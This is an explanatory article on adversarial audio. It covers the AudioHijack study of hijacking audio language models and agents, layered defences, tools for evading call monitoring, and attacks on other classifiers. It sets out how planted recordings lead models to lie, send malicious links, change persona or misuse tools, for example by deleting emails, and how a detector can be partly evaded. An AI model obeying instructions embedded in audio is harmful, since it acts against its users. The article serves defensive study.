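| Stating something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse of tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

An attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues built the recordings for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini on downloadable versions of the same models. Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model, and most of the attack's success rates are lower on it. The researchers say that the attack doesn't yet transfer well between model families. They also chose recordings that had worked on their own copies, so an attacker's first attempt would probably succeed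 less often.

The researchers tested simple agents with tools they had defined, and didn't test finished products such as phones or smart speakers. They supplied all the recordings as sound files and played none through a loudspeaker. The lack of playback matters less here than it did for DolphinAttack, because the user submits the file. But the results don't show that a sound playing in a room could take over a listening assistant.

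### Defences inside the model

Adding a warning and an example of an attack to the model's instructions lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of normal replies. This check missed nearly all the false refusals, since a refusal can look like an ordinary answer.

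The best detector, which used the model's attention, caught 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. If half the test recordings were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 1.9 per cent of normal recordings. At that rate, 10,000 recordings containing only one attack would produce about 190 false alarms. An attacker who knew about the detector could reduce the detection rate to 69 per cent by manipulating attention less, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points.

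### What a transcript changes

All 13 models in the AudioHijack study take in sound directly, so the study doesn't measure how well the attack would work on older assistants, whose language models receive only a transcript.

Giving the model a transcript instead of audio blocks attacks that use an echo to affect the model's attention without producing words. The attacker must then make the recogniser write an instruction, and targeted attacks of this kind that work on one recogniser rarely work on another. The software can also keep the transcript, so a person can later see why the assistant sent an email.

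But the attacker can still put the instruction into words. If a speaker in the recording says "delete all emails", an accurate recogniser will transcribe it and the language model may obey it. The attacker could also hide the sentence with the methods described earlier, which work very well in sound files if the recogniser is a public model. Using a transcript also loses tone of voice and other sounds, and makes the assistant slower to reply.

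A developer could keep the direct model and run a separate recogniser beside it as a check. If the user asked for a summary and the transcript contained no request to send anything, the software could block an email. This check wouldn't stop an instruction that someone had spoken aloud.

### Safeguards outside the model

The program that carries out an assistant's actions can enforce limits, such as requiring confirmation, even after an attacker has taken control of the model's output. A fixed spoken "yes" is weak confirmation because the attacker's recording can include it. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues tried spoken puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but Google's recogniser transcribed more than half of them perfectly. A check of the speaker's voice is also weak because a cloned voice can pass it.

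Confirmation on the user's phone avoids these problems because sound alone can't press a button. The phone should show the actual recipient and file, taken from the command the program is about to run, since a hijacked model could produce a false description of the action. Confirming takes time, and the assistant is no longer hands-free. At five seconds each, one confirmation a day takes half an hour a year, and 20 a day take about ten hours. Someone who approves that many will probably stop reading them, and confirmation fails if the user approves a harmful action by habit.

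Voxtral-Mini's results are some evidence that asking for confirmation helps. The model often asked before sending the calendar by email, and that attack succeeded only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 83 and 95 per cent for the other two models. But unlike a program that always asks, the model decided when to ask, so an attacker might find a recording that makes it skip this step.

Narrow permissions prevent some actions altogether. For example, an assistant that summarises meetings doesn't need permission to send email. The drawback is that users have to grant access for each new kind of task or switch to another assistant. An attacker can still misuse the permissions the assistant does have. Even web search can leak information if the assistant puts private details into the query, so developers have to consider which data the assistant can read as well as which tools it can use.

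Making actions reversible limits the damage without asking the user every time. A program could hold each email for ten minutes and keep deleted files for a month. Holding emails delays urgent ones, and both safeguards only work if the user notices the unwanted action in time. Carlini and colleagues warn that people get used to beeps and lights and start to ignore them. Some harms also can't be reversed, such as a burglar entering through an unlocked door or someone else reading a file.

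The most direct defense against AudioHijack is to treat submitted audio as data, so that nothing in it can trigger an action. The warning failed in the tests, which suggests that developers can't achieve this just by telling the model to do it. They could instead give the recording to a model without tools and let a separate program act only on the user's own request. This would be less convenient, because a request like "Add the dates in this voicemail to my calendar" would need an extra step in which the program accepts only dates and the user checks them. The separation also doesn't help when the attack comes through the microphone the user speaks into, as with the television commercials.

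Even with all these safeguards, an altered recording can make the model give a false answer. If a user asks which account number a supplier left in a voicemail and the model gives the attacker's account number instead, the user may make the payment themselves and confirm it on their own phone.

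## Do the same differences hold for filters and other classifiers?

The owner of a voice assistant wants it to understand speech, and the attacker is usually an outsider. In call monitoring and content moderation, however, the speaker may want recognition to fail.

Prisons already monitor calls on a large scale. LEO Technologies has a five-year, $106 million contract to supply the US Federal Bureau of Prisons with software that transcribes, translates and searches inmates' communications, according to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026). Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* explains that the software uses Amazon Transcribe to produce the text, then searches it for coded language and possible threats. A competitor, Securus Technologies, claims that its model can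 detect crimes while people are still planning them, Scripps News reports.

### Who needs only one success?

Evading a monitor is easier than inserting a false dose into a transcript, because almost any transcription error hides what was said. Such untargeted attacks also transfer better between recognisers than targeted ones.

The operator of a moderation filter may be satisfied if it catches 99 per cent of banned clips, but each uploader whose clip gets through has fully succeeded. An uploader who can try 100 different versions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the tries are independent. Banning the account after the first detected attempt removes most of that advantage.

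A caller who wants lasting privacy, by contrast, needs every sensitive sentence protected, because an eavesdropper needs to transcribe only one. If a tool spoils the transcript of 82 per cent of sentences, and a conversation contains ten sensitive ones, the chance of spoiling all ten is 0.82^10, or about 14 per cent.

### Speech for people but not for software

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of this kind, AudioShield, which alters a caller's voice before it reaches a program such as Zoom. Like the attack by Liao and colleagues described earlier, it adds a perturbation δ to an encoded version of the speech, and a decoder then generates the whole utterance from the result. The perturbation is universal, so the software doesn't have to search for a new one during the call. The team found it by making the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech2 transcribe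 many recordings as "open the door". Other recognisers only have to get the caller's words wrong, not write that phrase. Making δ resemble the encoded sound of the phrase helped it work on other recognisers, and raised the share of protected clips on Alibaba's service from 55 to 81 per cent.

Jin and colleagues counted a clip as protected if the recogniser got at least half its characters wrong. They tested 2,000 clips of one to five seconds.

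| Recogniser | Clips protected | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 99.5% |

The four commercial services had word error rates of 2.6 to 4.1 per cent on unaltered speech. However, "open the door" was a favourable choice. Across ten phrases, the average protection rate on iFlytek was 70.6 per cent, and with the worst phrase, only 56 per cent of clips were protected. A clip can also count as protected even if the transcript still contains the one word the eavesdropper is searching for.

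The altered speech sounds worse than ordinary speech. Forty-nine listeners rated its quality 2.9 out of 5 on average, while three earlier methods scored 1.6 or lower. The listeners didn't write down what they heard, so the ratings don't show how many words the other person on a call would miss. In a live test, AudioShield protected eight or nine of ten clips, depending on the service, and delayed the speech by 409 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable, but a delay that long can make people talk over each other.

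Smoothing AudioShield's protected speech or removing its high frequencies barely helped the eavesdropper, and passing it through the encoder and decoder again made it unintelligible to people as well. The team didn't test a recogniser retrained on protected speech, though an eavesdropper could use their published code to generate as much training material as needed. Retraining of this kind prevented most of the errors in tests by Nafez and colleagues. It might prevent fewer with AudioShield, because AudioShield regenerates the whole utterance, whereas the attack in those tests added faint noise.

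Protected calls can also attract attention. One detector compares the transcript of the first three quarters of a recording with the transcript of the whole. It scored 0.88 against AudioShield, while guessing would score 0.5. An eavesdropper could use it to pick out protected calls for a person to listen to.

### Recordings that outlast the protection

An eavesdropper who keeps the recording can try again with each new recogniser. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with photographs. Programs such as Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, alter photos before people post them online. A face recogniser trained on the altered photos should fail to identify those people in unaltered ones.

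Someone who alters a photo before posting it has to commit to one alteration, while the company that collects the photo can wait for a better face recognition model. Fawkes, a tool that makes such alterations, came out in July 2020 and no longer worked against a model released in March 2021. A company that didn't want to wait could run Fawkes on other photos and train a model to ignore its changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues contrast this with evading a camera in person, where the operator has to commit to a model and the evader can adapt.

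An altered phone call has features of both. It may evade a monitor that has to raise an alarm during the call, but the recording can't change afterwards. People can still understand the speech, so a better recogniser could transcribe it later. Voice profiles raise the same issue. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is considering software that would build them from millions of detainees' archived calls, including the voices of the people outside who answer. In October 2026 the agency told vendors that it had not specified how long it would keep the profiles.

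Cleaning an old recording doesn't always help the collector, though. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) tests noise that hides who is speaking while leaving the words recognisable, with a word error rate of at most 2.6 per cent. Most cleaning methods weakened the noise but also distorted the voice, which made the speaker harder to identify. This result applies to today's cleaning methods, but the collector can wait for better ones.

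### Should people be able to evade monitoring?

Those who object to monitoring point out that prisoners have little choice. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, phone calls are often prisoners' only contact with their families, and although prisoners know that Securus records the calls, they probably don't know that it may train a model on the recordings. The people they call, who haven't been convicted of anything, are in the same position.

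Monitoring has also uncovered serious crimes. The ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls* describes an inmate who threatened to kill the judge and prosecutor in his case, and another who ran a prostitution ring from prison. LEO Technologies supplied the transcript of the threat. Cases a vendor chooses to publicise can't show how many threats its software missed or how many harmless calls it flagged.

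AudioShield leaves a call understandable to an investigator who has a reason to listen, so it mainly makes it harder to search everybody's calls. This is a good argument for it where monitoring covers people nobody suspects. The argument is weaker in prisons, where software may find a threat in a call that no person would have played. Prisoners could hardly use such a tool anyway, since they can't install software on a prison telephone.

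Evasion can also harm bystanders. Jin and colleagues warn that protected speech played aloud in public could disrupt other people's accessibility tools, such as live captions, and they recommend headphones. The photo tools failed quickly, so legal limits on what companies and agencies may collect and keep would probably protect people for longer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reach the same conclusion about faces.

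### Road signs, malware and spam

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked of several classifiers whether a real attacker would bother with a small, hidden change.

| Classifier | Who controls the input | Costly error | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign detector | Road authority, but anyone can reach the sign | A car doesn't stop | Knock the sign over or cover it |
| Malware detector | Attacker, who must keep the program working | A harmful program runs | Disguise the code freely |
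| Spam filter | Sender, who must get a message across | An important email disappears | Misspell words or put the text in a picture |
| Face watchlist | Person in front of the camera | A banned person gets in | Wear a disguise |

Knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing or misleading signs anyway, because signs blow over and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A hidden attack could last longer than a fallen sign, which road crews will replace. An altered sign that looks normal to people could mislead every vulnerable car that passes for weeks, like a reusable recording. The remedy is still much the same, since a car that approaches junctions cautiously when a sign is missing is also safer when it misreads one.

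Malware authors write the whole file, so they have no reason to limit themselves to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy statistical detectors assuming that a determined attacker can get past them. Such a detector can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers, or for sending files to the right expert.

Spammers and filter operators both care about average results. If a filter stops 99 per cent of a million messages, 10,000 still arrive, which may be enough to make a profit. Recipients report the spam that gets through, so the operator can see the attack and train the filter on those messages. One team did this for deliberately misspelled words. But the operator can't simply make the filter stricter, because losing an important email is worse than receiving an advertisement.

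Gilmer and colleagues tested how useful protection against small changes is for filters that look for banned pictures. They took the best defence at the time for recognising handwritten digits and changed only the background, leaving each digit clearly readable. The model got every altered image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, after a median of six tries. The defence had protected the model only against the kind of change it was built for, although digits are far simpler than photographs and a website might ban the uploader before the sixth try.

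These comparisons are from 2018, and some have held up better than others. Knocking over a sign is as easy as it was then, but the easiest attack on a malware detector or a face recogniser depends on products and tools that change from year to year.

### Watchlists and entry checks

A face recogniser can serve two purposes that give an attacker opposite aims. Let s_i be the similarity between the face at the camera and the stored photo of person i, and t the operating threshold. A watchlist of banned people raises an alarm when

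max over i of s_i > t

A banned person on the list wants every score to stay below t. An entry check admits a person claiming to be j if s_j > t, so an impostor needs s_j to be high. Raising t therefore helps the banned person and hinders the impostor. Covering part of the face may be enough to avoid a match, but it won't make anyone look like a chosen employee.

Gilmer and colleagues imagine a banned group that needs to get only one member inside. If each of ten members has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the face-recognition cameras, the chance that at least one gets in is 89 per cent. Guards who don't know the members' faces may still stop anyone whose face is covered, so the disguise has to look natural. At an entry check, a guard may also compare the visitor with the stored photo. An impostor would then prefer a good mask to patterned glasses, which deceive the software but not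 the guard.

Newer systems may make disguise harder. Biometric Update reports LEO Technologies' claim that its new camera software identifies people by their gait as well as their face.

The same company's voice product checks that a caller's voice matches the PIN used and searches old calls for unknown speakers. A prisoner who uses another inmate's PIN wants to match that inmate's voice, as an impostor does at a bank, while an unknown speaker in an old call wants to avoid matching anyone.

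### Medical images

Few people would want a classifier to miss a tumour, but a clinic could have a financial reason to cause false detections if an insurer paid for treatment whenever the classifier labelled a scan as diseased.

Such a fraud is possible but fairly unattractive. The clinic could more easily submit another patient's scan, or choose the worst-looking of several images. A hidden perturbation lets the clinic use the patient's real scan, but it deceives only the software, so a doctor who checked the claim would see healthy tissue. If the insurer had doctors review a random 1 per cent of claims, a clinic with ten false claims would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding review, but with 1,000 the chance would fall to about 0.004 per cent.

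The motive is therefore most plausible where payment is automatic, nobody reviews the images and each claim is worth a lot. Gilmer and colleagues point out that cheque fraud has a similar weakness. A machine may read a larger amount than the one written, but a bank clerk who looks at the cheque will see the difference.

### What is different about sound

For all these classifiers, it matters how freely the attacker can choose the input and whether an easier attack exists. An open microphone also lets an attacker change what someone else appears to say. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes how a sound played towards a live transcription system could make captions unreadable or add decisions to the minutes that nobody at the meeting made. A spammer, by contrast, can't rewrite a colleague's email on its way to the filter. Road signs are the closest parallel, because strangers can reach them too.

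Sound also takes longer to inspect than images. A moderator can look over a page of pictures in seconds, but a million five-minute calls contain about 83,000 hours of speech. Someone who listens to a protected call will hear the right words, and won't notice anything wrong unless they read the transcript as they listen.

A call monitor doesn't get the reports that help a spam filter improve, because callers never see the transcript. If one call in 100,000 is protected, a random sample of 1,000 calls has a 1 per cent chance of including one. The operator would do better to sample calls whose transcripts make no sense, although many of those will come from people with bad lines or unfamiliar accents.
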